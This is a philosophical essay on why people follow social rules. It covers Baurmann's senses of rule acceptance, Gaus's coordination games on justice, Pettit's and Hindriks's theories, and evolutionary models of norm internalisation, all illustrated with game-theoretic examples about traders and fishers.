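It follows that enough members see the rule from the internal point of view. Baurmann thinks this argument works only for one meaning of "accept". A person might want everyone else to follow a rule, which he calls the internal point of view "in the enforcement sense". She might also want to follow it herself, which he calls "the compliance sense". Hart's internal point of view includes both, but Baurmann argues that a rule can exist even if people accept it only in the enforcement sense.

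He reasons that a standard becomes a social fact when somebody wants people to meet it. If you want me to send the goods, what you want is, in effect, that I *should* send them. This makes you the rule's author and me its addressee. A rule can therefore apply to everybody in a group as long as each member has someone else who wants him to follow it.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two traders, each wants the other to be honest, whatever she intends to do herself. If the second trader sends the goods instead of an empty box, the first gets 3 instead of 0 if she is honest and 5 instead of 1 if she cheats. In a town of 100 such traders, each has 99 others telling her that she ought to send the goods. Each would like to be the one exception, but would also prefer a town where everyone is honest to one where everyone cheats. They can demand honesty, complain about cheats and punish them without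 anyone accepting the rule as a standard for her own conduct. Whether they send the goods depends on repeated dealings, reputation and sanctions.

Hart's gunman is a problem for this account because he too wants someone to do something and is ready to enforce it. If the victim has no obligation just because the gunman wants the money, it is not obvious why a trader should have one because 99 people want the goods. Baurmann could answer that the traders, unlike the gunman and his victim, share an interest in what they demand of each other, since they all prefer general obedience to the rule to general disobedience. That makes their demands look more like a rule, but a trader who can cheat safely still has no reason of his own to regard their criticism as legitimate, as people do in Hart's account.

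Baurmann also denies that judges have to accept the rule of recognition. A judge who sends a thief to prison for two years needs to understand which statutes count as law and what they require, but he may apply them only because he is paid to or is afraid not to. Under a dictatorship, a small group can force every judge to treat the ruler's will as law. Baurmann finds it hard to believe that a state under the rule of law could survive if all its judges wanted to break its rules whenever they could, because such states function without constant surveillance. He adds that self-interested judges may be content to follow the rule of recognition, since it spares them the effort of working out what the law is and relieves them of some responsibility for their decisions. These benefits would help Kant's devils in routine cases, but not when a litigant offers a bribe.

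### When following a rule doesn't pay

Someone who accepts a rule in the compliance sense may do so only if others follow it too. Self-interest is enough for this in a coordination game. The stone carter wants to keep to the uphill rule as long as the grain carter does. Repeated dealings can also lead the traders to accept a rule on this condition, but Baurmann points out that their underlying wishes don't change. Each would still rather cheat while the others stay honest, and will do so given a safe opportunity.

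He therefore distinguishes two stronger attitudes. A person who accepts a rule in the commitment sense follows it when enough others do, whether or not it benefits her, while someone who accepts it in the categorical sense follows it regardless of what others do.

| Sense | Attitude to the rule | Can self-interest alone produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Wants others to follow it | Yes, if she gains when they do |
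| Compliance | Wants to follow it herself, perhaps only if enough others do | Yes, where following it pays |
| Commitment | Follows it if enough others do, whether or not it pays | No |
| Categorical | Follows it whatever others do and whether or not it pays | No |

Internalisation requires at least the commitment sense. Gaus's rule-following punishers combine this with the enforcement sense.

Baurmann names three conditions under which self-interest may not be enough to sustain rules, which may then need committed followers. People may move around too much to have lasting relationships, they may be too anonymous for others to monitor, or there may be so many of them that one person's contribution hardly matters.

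The first two conditions reinforce each other. In the repeated game, a trader who values next month's payoff at 0.9 times this month's will be honest if her partner would discover at least one breach in nine. If people move away so often that this weight falls to 0.6, her partner would have to discover at least two in three to keep her honest, and he is less likely to do that among strangers.

The size of a group affects whether its members gain by contributing. Suppose villagers maintain a sea wall, and a worker gives up 1 unit of benefit to do a day's work that brings the village 5 units, shared equally. In a village of four, she gets back 1.25 from her own work, so she gains by working even if nobody else does. In a village of 1,000, she gets back 0.005, and her absence makes no visible difference to the wall.

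Baurmann suggests that a rule might need some categorical followers if people can't tell what others are doing. It might also need them to get started, since committed followers might all wait for one another to go first. These are hypotheses. He doesn't present evidence that modern societies are too mobile and anonymous for self-interest to sustain rules, and a credit record can make a stranger's past easier to check than a neighbour's.

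### Holding oneself accountable

Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, thinks that social morality requires more than following rules out of self-interest. He describes a practice of accountability in which each person knows which acts others will hold her accountable for, and feels guilt and regret if she commits them. He argues that someone who follows a rule out of self-interest doesn't yet have enough reason to hold herself accountable for following it.

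Suppose a trader sends an empty box because she is sure nobody will be able to prove it, but a postal clerk weighed the parcel. She will regret sending it, much as she would regret a bad investment. When her trading partner says that she has wronged him, she understands the complaint, and would make the same one in his place. But by her own standards, her only mistake was thinking that nobody could prove it, and she would have made no mistake if the clerk had been off sick that day.

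Baurmann's traders can still hold one another accountable by demanding compensation from a cheat. He may pay to save his reputation, but he won't agree that he deserved the blame. So the traders have a social-moral rule, though not in Gaus's fuller sense, which requires the rule itself to motivate people. Gaus's argument therefore doesn't show that the traders would stop complying with the rule.

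Hart says that we tend to class a rule as part of a group's morality when the pressure behind it depends heavily on shame, remorse and guilt. Remorse makes a practical difference because it can lead someone to confess to a breach that nobody else knows about, which a trader who never blames herself won't do.

Feuds seem more likely among people who sincerely resent others' breaches and excuse their own than among pure calculators, even though calculators don't blame themselves either. People often retaliate out of indignation when others punish them for something they don't think was wrong. A pure calculator would hit back only if she expected to gain by it, since the punishment is already in the past.

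### Whether a conscience is one more preference

An economist may object that someone who internalises a rule is still reasoning instrumentally. On this view, she prefers keeping her promises to making money, as other people prefer tea to coffee, and she does what best satisfies her preferences. The traders' payoffs seemed to support this, since internalising the rule "send the goods if the other does" had the same effect as subtracting 3 from the value of cheating a cooperator.

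Gaus accepts part of this. He says that a preference is only a ranking, and that a utility function represents a consistent set of rankings mathematically. He cites John Rawls's observation that a utility function could represent even the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who believed that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, and must weigh them against each other. So Gaus can allow that a person weighs a rule against the other things she values, and that numbers could express these weights. But the numbers don't explain why she gives the rule any weight. Gaus considers it a tautology to say that she keeps promises because she prefers to.

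In *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior* (2007), the German economist Viktor Vanberg notes that we can't imagine evidence against the claim that people choose what they prefer, so the claim explains nothing until someone specifies their preferences. In standard rational choice theory, people have preferences over outcomes and value actions only for their expected results. A preference for acting in a certain way, apart from the results, belongs to a different theory.

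One of the two fundraisers wants the clinic to have more money, which is an unselfish preference over outcomes. If she also keeps her promise not to approach the other's donors when breaking it would raise more, she has a preference over actions too. Vanberg says in a later paper in German, *Rationalität, Regelbefolgung und Emotionen* (2008), that moral principles typically concern how people pursue their goals, not what the goals are. He thinks that economists who explain fair behaviour by a "preference for fairness" often confuse the two kinds of preference, because the phrase can mean either caring how much other people end up with or being disposed to follow rules of fairness.

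The economist might reply that "a world in which I kept my promise" is also an outcome. But someone who only wanted as many promises kept as possible would break one of her own to make two other people keep theirs, and most people who have internalised the rule would not. The economist can describe the outcome more precisely, as "my keeping this promise now". That fits the choice these people make, but only because the description now includes the action itself, and the economist could redescribe any choice in the same way.

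*Rational Choice and Rule-Following Behavior* goes further and argues that no suitable ranking exists for some rules. A tie-breaking rule is one example. If someone regards two options as equally good and follows a rule to pick the first, a ranking that places the first higher misdescribes what she thinks of them.

Vanberg also considers the bad conscience that people feel when they break a rule. An economist could count it among the drawbacks of breaking the rule, and Vanberg agrees that people sometimes weigh it against what they would gain. In his view, though, they have then stopped following the rule and started deciding case by case, because following a rule means not calculating the consequences each time.

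A person with a conscience can stop to think before obeying a rule. A treasurer tempted to embezzle may work out how much she would gain and still refuse because the money isn't hers.

Self-interest can also give people a reason to follow a rule without calculating. Vanberg draws on the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ronald Heiner, who argued that people with limited knowledge may do better by following rules than by trying to make the best choice each time. Suppose a trader gains 2 when she cheats undetected and loses 12 when she is found out. If she is right eight times in ten when she thinks cheating is safe, then over ten attempts she gains 16 and loses 24, so she would do better never to cheat. If she is right nine times in ten, she gains 18 and loses 12, so she does better by trusting her judgement. The argument therefore gives a reason for honesty only to people who often misjudge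 when cheating is safe, and Hume's knave rarely does.

If the economist includes even a preference for following rules among people's motives, the dispute is only about words. It becomes substantive if he claims that rules would survive among people who care only about outcomes. Unless such people mind the effects on others, they should break a rule for smaller and smaller gains as the chance of discovery falls towards zero. People who have internalised the rule should keep to it until the gain exceeds the weight they give it, and that weight should not depend on the chance of discovery.

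### Combining rules and self-interest

Most people probably have both kinds of motive. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that rules usually guide what people do, and that self-interest does so only when needed. Hindriks (2021) sets out and criticises this theory in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*.

In Pettit's account, people ordinarily act on thoughts such as "this is how we do things here". They start to think about their own interests only when following the rule threatens to leave them badly off. They then notice the drawbacks of breaking it, such as the disapproval they would face, and so they keep following it. Pettit compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't push the ball, but would keep it on course if it began to stray. Self-interest has what he calls "virtual control" over behaviour in the same way. Rules explain why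 a practice persists from day to day, and self-interest explains why it survives disturbances.

If Pettit is right, people could sincerely follow rules for the rules' own sake, and yet the practice might survive if they stopped caring about the rules, because self-interest would then keep them complying. But this standby role of self-interest, which Pettit calls virtual control, works only where compliance serves people's interests. A trader tempted by a large and perfectly safe theft may consider her interests and find that they favour the theft. Virtual control therefore makes a rule more robust where people already have a selfish reason to be honest, but does not protect it against the secret breaches that worried Hume.

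Hindriks objects that self-interest seems to motivate people throughout Pettit's own examples. Pettit suggests that slave owners kept slaves for ordinary cultural reasons, and thought about the expense of giving them up only when somebody challenged the practice. Hindriks replies that they bought slaves in a market to get cheap labour. He also objects that Pettit's theory explains a given act by either the rule or self-interest, although people often act from both. He cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people typically follow a new norm because of sanctions and gradually come to see it as legitimate.

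Hindriks's alternative, the "rules-and-equilibrium theory", treats a rule as one reason among others in a game-theoretic model. The rule's existence can itself motivate people, adding to the influence of sanctions, but it may still not be enough to make them comply. In one of his examples, guests are supposed to bring a bottle of wine to a dinner party, and many feel some motivation to follow the rule but come without one. Hindriks argues that a rule can govern a practice even when behaviour departs from it.

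The two theories can make different predictions. Suppose a trader would gain 2 by cheating a cooperator, expects to lose 1 in fines if she does, and gives the rule a weight of 1.2. In Hindriks's theory, she adds the fine to the rule's weight, gets 2.2, and sends the goods because this is more than the gain of 2. In Pettit's theory, if the temptation is large enough to make her think about her interests, she compares the gain of 2 with only the fine of 1 and cheats.

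If all the traders in a town are like her and Hindriks is right, honest trade there depends on both conscience and fines. It is also fragile, because if the expected fine fell from 1 to 0.7, they would all start to cheat, even though they cared about the rule as much as before.

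## How people who disagree settle on one rule, and what instrumental reasoners do instead

Those traders agree on what the rule is, even when they start to cheat. But people who are willing to follow a fair rule often disagree about which rule is fair. Suppose two families fish a small lake and must limit their combined catch to 100 baskets a week or the fish will run out. Alf, who has a small household, thinks a fair rule would give each boat an equal share, which is 50 baskets. Betty, who has a large one, thinks a household's share should depend on how many people it feeds, which would give Alf 30 and her 70. Both are sincere, and each would say the same if they swapped households.

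If Alf and Betty each take the share they believe is just, they take 120 baskets in total, and each thinks the other is stealing. Gaus finds the general point in Kant, who held that even good-natured and righteous people live without justice if each does what seems just to him regardless of what others think. Alf and Betty need to converge on one rule, and Gaus uses two games to show when people like them will do so.

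### Two games about justice

In the Go Your Own Way Game, each player works out what everybody ought to do and concludes that he ought to do it himself, whether or not anyone else does. Alf ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. Both follow his rule.
2. He follows his rule and Betty follows hers.
3. He follows Betty's rule and she follows his.
4. Both follow Betty's rule.

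Alf cares most about acting justly himself, but he would still rather see one person act justly than nobody. Betty's ranking has the same form, with the rules swapped. Each cell of the table gives Alf's ranking first.

| | Betty follows equal shares | Betty follows shares by need |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf follows equal shares** | 1st, 4th | 2nd, 2nd |
| **Alf follows shares by need** | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 1st |

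Alf prefers to follow equal shares whatever Betty does. If she follows equal shares too, he gets the outcome he ranks 1st instead of the one he ranks 3rd. If she follows shares by need, he gets his 2nd choice instead of his 4th. Betty reasons in the same way about her own rule, so they follow different rules. In Baurmann's terms, they accept their rules in the categorical sense.

The two traders in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that they would both have done better by cooperating. But every other outcome in Alf and Betty's table is worse for at least one of them, so as far as justice goes, they have nothing to gain from a treaty. Gaus expects Alf and Betty's relations to get worse, as each punishes the other and provokes retaliation.

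Players of the Reconciliation Game think of justice differently. They see it largely as a matter of living under shared rules, so that nobody can achieve much of it alone. Alf still thinks equal shares would be the best rule, but he now ranks the outcomes as follows:

1. Both follow his rule.
2. Both follow Betty's rule.
3. Each follows their own rule.
4. Each follows the other's rule.

| | Betty follows equal shares | Betty follows shares by need |
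|---|---|---|
| **Alf follows equal shares** | 1st, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
| **Alf follows shares by need** | 4th, 4th | 2nd, 1st |

Either rule is now stable if both follow it. If both follow shares by need, Alf would move from his 2nd choice to his 3rd if he alone went back to equal shares. The game has the same structure as the carters' game, though Alf and Betty still disagree about which rule is more just.

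According to Gaus, which game a person plays depends on how important it is to her, morally, to share rules with others instead of acting on her own judgement alone, and on how much less just she thinks the other person's rule is than her own. As an invented example, suppose Alf scores equal shares at 10 for justice and Betty's rule, shares by need, at 7, and sharing a rule is worth a further 5 to him. Sharing Betty's rule then scores 12, which beats following his own rule alone at 10. If Betty had proposed taking 95 baskets for herself, he might have scored her rule at only 2. Sharing it would then score 7, and he would follow his own rule instead. In general, he reconciles when the importance of sharing exceeds the difference in justice he sees between the rules.

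So the same person can play one game over fish and the other over abortion. Players of different kinds can also meet. If Betty will follow her own rule whatever happens, and Alf prefers sharing either rule to acting alone, Alf will adopt hers. This gives flexible people some reason to pretend to be stubborn.

### The eligible set

Now suppose more families settle by the lake and propose other rules. Some want to draw lots each year, some want to favour the families who have lived there longest, and some want to sell shares to the highest bidder. Three of the villagers have the following views.

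| | Rules they would share, best first | Rules they think are worse than having no shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf** | Equal shares, lots, need | Longest residence, highest bidder |
| **Betty** | Need, lots, equal shares | Highest bidder, longest residence |
| **Carla** | Longest residence, equal shares, need, lots | Highest bidder |

All three could accept equal shares, need or lots. Gaus (2018) calls such a group of rules the "socially eligible set", meaning the proposed rules that everyone, or as close to everyone as possible, has sufficient reason to think at least minimally worth endorsing and following. Any rule in the set passes the test of public justification, which requires that each person subject to a rule have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to endorse it. Carla's favourite rule fails the test, so she will have to accept another.

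The set of acceptable rules narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. In *Moral Equilibria* (2011), an exchange with critics in Cato Unbound, Gaus describes social and political morality as an "impure" coordination game with several equilibria, in which people want to share a rule but disagree about which. It could suitably be called the Kantian coordination game, because Kant asked each person to act as a lawmaker for everybody, and lawmakers who disagree need to find a law they can all accept. Gaus thinks philosophers can help identify the acceptable rules but can't show that only one is acceptable. Which one a society adopts depends on its history and on what its members do.

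As in other coordination games, nobody does better by being the only one to depart from the shared rule, but here each person judges what is better by her own moral standards. Gaus says that someone who finds a rule too unjust to share may instead respond to it prudently, for example by obeying it to stay out of trouble, as a narrow instrumental reasoner would.

The philosopher Fred D'Agostino worries that in a deeply divided society the eligible set will be empty. This could happen in the village if it had one more member, Dora, who believes that nobody may divide up the lake and would rather fall out with all her neighbours than accept a rule that does. If a rule must satisfy everybody to be eligible, her objection leaves the set empty.

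Gaus's phrase "as near as possible" is meant for people like Dora. He calls them "maximum integrity agents" because they value their own integrity above reconciliation with others, and he gives devout believers and Kantian moral philosophers as examples. He thinks they tend to be unfit to live with many other people, though he doesn't call them unreasonable. He adds that hardly anyone rejects social morality as a whole. Dora, for example, might refuse to accept the rule about the lake and still keep her promises.

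Gaus argues that politics makes wider divisions look deeper than they are. American Democrats and Republicans share many rules about property and bodily harm, and his own neighbourhood, which had about as many hybrids as pickup trucks, still ran an active residents' organisation. This is casual evidence, and he accepts that abortion is a deep moral disagreement. He is more persuasive when he argues more generally that people who disagree about the rules of property mostly agree that there have to be some.

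Some matters don't require everyone to share one rule. Gaus's example is sexual morality in the 1960s, when students adopted new rules among themselves while many towns and rural areas kept the old ones. The same students couldn't informally change the rules of property, because it's hard to deal with someone who doesn't recognise what you own. The lake is more like property in that it needs a shared rule.

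### The bandwagon effect

If several rules are acceptable, people still have to settle on the same one. A rule becomes more worth sharing as more people follow it, which helps them converge. Gaus describes this as a case of increasing returns, and it can start a bandwagon.

A simple example, separate from Gaus's own simulation, shows how a bandwagon depends on his two questions. Say the village has grown to 100 families, of whom 60 follow equal shares and 40 follow shares by need. Sharing a rule with the whole village would be worth *s* to a family, and sharing it with a fraction *x* of the village is worth *sx*. A family that favours shares by need thinks it better than equal shares by an amount *g*. It will switch to equal shares when

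*sx* > *s*(1 − *x*) + *g*, which means *x* > 0.5 + *g*/(2*s*).

If *g* is 0.4 times *s*, the family joins once more than 70% of the village follow equal shares. If *g* is as large as *s*, the family never joins. The ratio *g*/*s* combines the answers to the two questions because it compares the moral gap with the importance of sharing.

Here are three villages in which the 40 families that favour shares by need have the same average ratio, 0.4.

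| Ratios among the 40 families | They switch when equal shares has more than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.4 | 70% | Nobody switches, and the village stays split 60 to 40 |
| Ten each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% | All 40 switch |
| Twenty at 0.1 and twenty at 0.7 | 55% and 85% | Twenty switch, and the village stays split 80 to 20 |

In the second village, the ten most flexible families switch straight away because 60% is enough for them. That takes equal shares to 70%, which is enough for the next ten, and so on until the most reluctant families join. In the first village, nobody is flexible enough to start. In the third, the flexible families switch, but there are no moderately flexible families to follow them, so the others don't switch.

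Gaus (2018), in *Self-organizing moral systems*, reached a similar conclusion using several basic agent-based models, which are computer simulations of individuals who respond to each other's choices. His agents acted on their own views of justice, including how much importance they gave to reconciling with others. More diversity sometimes made agreement more likely. Gaus reports elsewhere that agents came to share rules under a surprising range of conditions, sometimes even when their views were polarised. High diversity tended to keep a bandwagon going until everyone followed one rule, including people who strongly preferred another and cared little about reconciling. But he says deep polarisation "certainly blocks reconciliation".

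The "sometimes" in his finding matters, because the outcome depends on how people's views are distributed. In the second village above, if the ten most flexible families had a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.1, they would wait for 62.5% and nobody would move. We can't learn from a model how views are distributed in a real society. But the result does count against the common assumption that people must become more alike before they can share moral rules.

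A bandwagon doesn't have to favour the better rule. Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, borrows an example from the economist Brian Arthur. Some fifteenth-century clocks ran anticlockwise, including one in a cathedral in Florence. Once most people used clockwise clocks, everyone else had a reason to use them too, but a few early accidents might have made anticlockwise clocks the standard. The village's result also depended on where it started. It would have ended up with shares by need if 60 families had started on that rule and 40 on equal shares, with the same spread of ratios among the 40.

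### Narrow instrumental reasoners on the same lake

Gaus's players choose between rules, but they don't have the option of agreeing to one and then quietly breaking it. The following example, which is not Gaus's, adds that option and replaces his players with narrow instrumental reasoners.

Alf and Betty have the lake to themselves again, but now each cares only about how many fish they get, whether they want them for themselves or for others. If both keep to the same catch limit, the one whose household it favours gets 6 and the other gets 5. If they openly follow different rules, they quarrel and overfish, and each gets 2. So far this looks like the Reconciliation Game, and they have good reason to agree on a rule.

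However, each can also bring in the agreed catch and then go out again for more. The extra fish are worth 2, and anyone caught loses 10. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the rule gains 2 and loses 10*p* on average, so complying is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 0.2. Whether they keep a rule therefore depends on how much they give up by complying and how likely they are to be caught.

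| Rule | Gain from a secret breach | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out at the same time | 0 | Any | None needed | Keep it |
| Catch limit, with fishing only by day | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | Keep it |
| Catch limit, with fishing at night | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Agree to it and break it |

**Following the rule requires no sacrifice.** The boats have to cross a sandbar, and it takes both crews to drag each one over, but Alf wants to set out at dawn and Betty after breakfast. Once they settle on a time, it lasts for the same reason the carters' uphill rule does. A bandwagon would work here too, because in a larger village everybody would want to set out when most of the others did.

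In such cases, instrumental reasoners may settle on a rule more easily than people with moral convictions, because they never refuse a useful rule for being unjust. In a village of them, nobody would hold out as Dora does unless every rule on offer served that person's goals badly.

Sometimes following the rule is costly, but others are watching. By day, each fisher can see the other's boat and count the baskets landed. Breaking the limit would gain a fisher 2 but lose them 9 on average. Both will keep to the same limit as long as somebody is ready to impose the penalty, which may just be the loss of future cooperation. According to the folk theorem, many different catch limits can be stable in this way.

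**Keeping the limit means a smaller catch, and nobody is watching.** At night the expected penalty is only 0.5, so Alf and Betty each do better by going out again, whatever the other does. Suppose each one's extra fishing takes fish worth 3 from the other. If both go out under equal shares, which favour Alf, he gets 6 + 2 − 3 − 0.5 = 4.5 and Betty gets 3.5. Both would have done better if both had kept the limit, so they are again in a mixed-motive game.

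But 4.5 and 3.5 are better than the 2 each would get from an open quarrel. Neither has a reason to denounce the rule, so both uphold it in public and break it after dark. A visitor who asked what the rule was would get the same answer from both and might think they had converged. Making them keep the rule at night would require raising the penalty from 10 to 40 or quadrupling the chance of detection.

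By contrast, an Alf who plays the Reconciliation Game knows that if he goes out again at night, he and Betty are not really sharing a rule, whether or not she finds out. He may still want fish as well as justice. If he adds his motives together, as Hindriks suggests people do, he must give the rule a weight of at least 1.5 to keep to it, because he would gain 2 by going out and the expected penalty is 0.5. If the chance of detection fell to zero, the rule would need a weight of 2.

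Some secret breaches are acts of conscience, though. Suppose the village has settled on shares by need, and Alf, a Go Your Own Way player, goes along with it only in public. He brings in his 30 baskets by day and catches another 20 at night, believing he has a right to them. He has internalised a rule, but it isn't the one the village follows. For a rule to hold when no one is watching, people have to internalise that rule, or at least accept that they should keep to whichever rule the group shares.

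Among instrumental reasoners, the power to punish can also determine the rule. Imagine several large and several small households on the lake, fishing by day. The large households own the only smokehouse, and anyone they shut out of it loses 10. The small households can only refuse to lend rope, and anyone they refuse loses 1. Under equal shares, mainly the large households want more than their limit. If only the small households punish them, they expect to lose 0.9 by taking 2 more, so they take it. Under shares by need, the small households want more, but they expect to lose 9 by taking it. The village therefore ends up with shares by need, although nobody has considered what anyone needs. If the small households had owned the smokehouse, the village would have ended up with equal shares.

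With these figures, the owners could go much further and enforce any rule, as long as a small household loses less than 9 by keeping it and still prefers staying to leaving. They could demand half its catch, for instance. The large households would keep to their own limits only if they were prepared to shut each other out too.

Power also matters among people with moral convictions. Gaus warns that a majority may play what he calls "We Go My Way", in which it doesn't let the minority go its own way. But in his theory, a rule that takes half of somebody's catch probably isn't eligible, because she lacks sufficient reason to endorse it. She may obey it, but she won't blame herself for breaking it. Narrow instrumental reasoners can object that such a rule is bad for them and try to take control of the smokehouse, but they have no further standard to appeal to.

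### What the games take for granted

Gaus may seem to explain why people converge on a rule only by assuming that they want to. Each player of the Reconciliation Game prefers sharing the other's rule to acting alone, so it is unsurprising that they end up sharing one.

Gaus makes a similar complaint about social contract theories, which he says decide in advance how much people should care about reconciliation. In his own account, each person decides this for herself, and some will decide that they don't care very much. He also argues that people who see justice as something they achieve together can benefit from moral cooperation, while those who see it as purely personal end up in conflict. This is a reason to be glad if one's neighbours hold the social view, but it doesn't show that the view is correct. Gaus accepts that the personal view is at least intelligible.

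Gaus's players want to share a rule, but so did the instrumental reasoners, who wanted a common catch limit. The players differ because Gaus assumes they care about what they actually do, and not only about what others see. This assumption removes the temptation to cheat before the game begins. The Reconciliation Game can therefore explain how people who already care about justice overcome their disagreements, but it can't show that a society needs such people. To show that, Gaus has to rely on his argument about rule-following punishers.

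Munger (2016), in *Human agency and convergence*, raises a different objection, arguing that nobody in a large society can tell which rules everyone has sufficient reason to endorse. He compares this with a problem in economics. In standard models of markets, every buyer and seller takes prices as given, which leaves nobody to change them. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras therefore imagined an auctioneer who raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus until supply matches demand in every market. Munger thinks Gaus needs an equally imaginary "Kantian Parliamentarian" to rule on which proposals are in order. The villagers can't do it themselves, because each argues from his own convictions and doesn't know everyone else's.

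Munger also doubts that a society can improve its rules while punishing people who depart from them. Gaus's partial answer is that rules are often ambiguous, and people can gradually shift how others interpret them without openly breaking them. When he was a boy, the rule about violence towards children allowed parents to smack them, though not too hard. Some parents began to interpret "violence" more strictly, and a mother who smacks her child in a supermarket now clearly breaks the rule. Legislation can also replace one eligible rule with another.

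Gaus addresses the need for a Parliamentarian in *Social morality and the primacy of individual perspectives*, where he declines the deeper commitments that Munger and other critics urge on him. He wants to avoid, as far as possible, moral claims that come from outside people's own points of view. His work on self-organisation suggests a more specific reply. In the village of 100 families, nobody had to know anyone else's ratio. Each family looked at how many others followed a rule and decided whether it could accept that rule, and this was enough for the second village to converge.

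This answers Munger's doubt about how people could converge, but not about how they could know that their rule is justified to everyone. If Alf sees Betty keep to equal shares, he can't tell whether she endorses the rule or is afraid of losing her place in the smokehouse. He needs to know this to blame her fairly if she breaks the rule, because in Gaus's view blame presupposes that she had reasons of her own to comply. Instrumental reasoners don't have this problem, because they can set a penalty without knowing whether anyone deserves it.

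People can also be badly wrong about whose endorsement they have. Munger mentions work he did with Jeffrey Grynaviski on the American South around 1830, when its elites were developing a racial justification for slavery. In their account, those elites saw themselves as constructing a public reason. The elites could reach a consensus without asking the people they enslaved. Those people had no sufficient reason to endorse the rules of slavery, so the rules could not have been eligible by Gaus's definition.

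## How many internalisers a society needs, according to evolutionary models

The villagers on Gaus's lake care about justice from the start. Researchers who build evolutionary models usually start with agents who care only about material gain, and ask whether agents who care about rules could spread among them. Some also ask how much cooperation there would be without agents who care about rules. In Gaus's story about rule-following punishers, each type of person behaves in a fixed way, but in most of the models below, agents have motives and choose what to do, and the strength of their motives evolves.

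### A weight on the norm

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, represent internalisation as a number *w* between 0 and 1, which each agent inherits. The agent chooses whichever act gives her the highest value of

(1 − *w*) × material payoff + *w* × *v*,

where *v* is the value of following the norm. She gets the second part only if she follows it.

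If a trader's partner is sending the goods and *v* is 3, honesty is worth 3(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 3 to her, and cheating is worth 5(1 − *w*). She therefore cheats if her weight *w* is below 0.4 and sends the goods if it is above 0.4. An expected fine of 1.5 would lower the material payoff from cheating from 5 to 3.5, and any weight above about 0.14 would then keep her honest.

A norm can also require people to punish cheats. If punishing a cheat lowers a person's payoff by 1 and *v* is again 3, she will punish when her weight is above 0.25. With a weight of 0.3, she would punish a cheat but would still cheat when she could do so safely, like the hypocrites who are a difficulty for Gaus.

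The number of children an agent has depends on her material payoff, not on the satisfaction she gets from following a norm. Within a single group, a trader who cheats therefore tends to leave more descendants than one who stays honest because she has internalised the norm. Internalisation can spread only if something offsets this disadvantage.

### Costly norms that spread with useful ones

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, supposes that people can internalise norms only if they carry a particular gene. Carriers can pick up norms from their parents and from the society around them. Some norms, such as good hygiene or planning for the future, benefit the person who holds them. Altruistic norms, such as bravery, benefit the group but harm the person who holds them. If the first kind of norm benefits carriers enough, the gene spreads, and altruistic norms spread with it.

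Gintis doubts that a knave would do better by washing when it is useful and ignoring the other norms. He argues that people pursue what they want, not what would leave them the most descendants, and that human wants evolved too slowly to keep up with rapid cultural change. Someone with no desire to wash therefore won't copy people who do. He also doubts that a gene could make people internalise only the useful norms, because nothing marks which norms are useful. For example, people commonly believe that immoral acts lead to disease, just as dirt does.

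Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, think this assumes people are more confused than they are. They argue that people probably copy others when they are unsure which option is best, not when the sacrifice is obvious. Going to war is obviously dangerous, and someone who passes up a theft can see what she is giving up.

In Gintis's model, an altruistic norm can last if social pressure outweighs the loss to those who follow it. Suppose nearly everybody follows the norm, but followers have 5% fewer surviving children than people who reject it. Suppose also that 30% of the children who do not get the norm from their parents adopt it through neighbours, teachers and rituals. The few people who reject the norm have slightly more children, but 30% of those children adopt it, so their share of the population shrinks.

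Gintis simulated 256 groups that began with 100 people each, about one in ten of whom followed an altruistic norm. The norm differed between groups and could help or harm them. Within 100 rounds, more than 85% of the population followed such a norm. No group with a harmful norm survived, and the norms that remained were close to the most beneficial possible.

These results depend heavily on the payoffs. An altruistic norm reduced its followers' fitness by 1% to 10%, while the best norms could add up to 100% of a person's baseline fitness if everyone in the group followed them. The model also leaves out people who cooperate from fear or for their reputation, because anyone without the gene can't follow the norm.

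Gintis accepts that a norm of always cooperating may demand too much to last, and suggests that a norm of punishing shirkers may demand little enough to survive. Take a hypothetical group of 100 in which half the members are punishers and shirking saves a person 2 units. To deter shirking, the 50 punishers must together take 2 units from each shirker, or 0.04 each. If punishers lose as much as they take and two people shirk, each punisher loses only 0.08 units, compared with the 2 units each loses by cooperating.

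### Norms of punishing and norms of joining in

Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations support the idea that punishment matters most. According to NIMBioS, the research institute where Gavrilets worked, the agents hunt together or defend themselves against predators ("us-vs.-nature" tasks) and compete with other groups, for instance over territory ("us-vs.-them" tasks). At first, norms hardly affect their choices. Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders, and promoting participation alone was not effective.

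Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated these simulations in finer detail. Their agents live in groups of 16, slightly larger than the groups in which Bowles and Gintis found that reciprocity essentially stopped evolving. In each of 40 rounds over a lifetime, an agent can contribute to a common project and punish those who don't. More cooperative groups are then more likely to leave descendant groups, and within each group, agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Half the members then move to other groups.

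Kido and Takezawa gave cooperating and punishing separate values between 0 and 1. When punishing had a high enough value relative to cooperating, more than 80% of agents cooperated, between 30% and 50% punished, and the agents' average weight on the norm settled between 0.2 and 0.4. When cooperating had a value of 1 and punishing 0.5, about 3% cooperated.

Kido and Takezawa suggest that praising cooperation so highly prevents it because free riders exploit the people who internalise the norm. The formula fits this explanation. If the norm puts a very high value on cooperating, even a small weight makes an agent cooperate among cheats, so she has fewer descendants. A small weight on a norm that highly values punishing makes her a punisher instead, and those around her then gain less by cheating.

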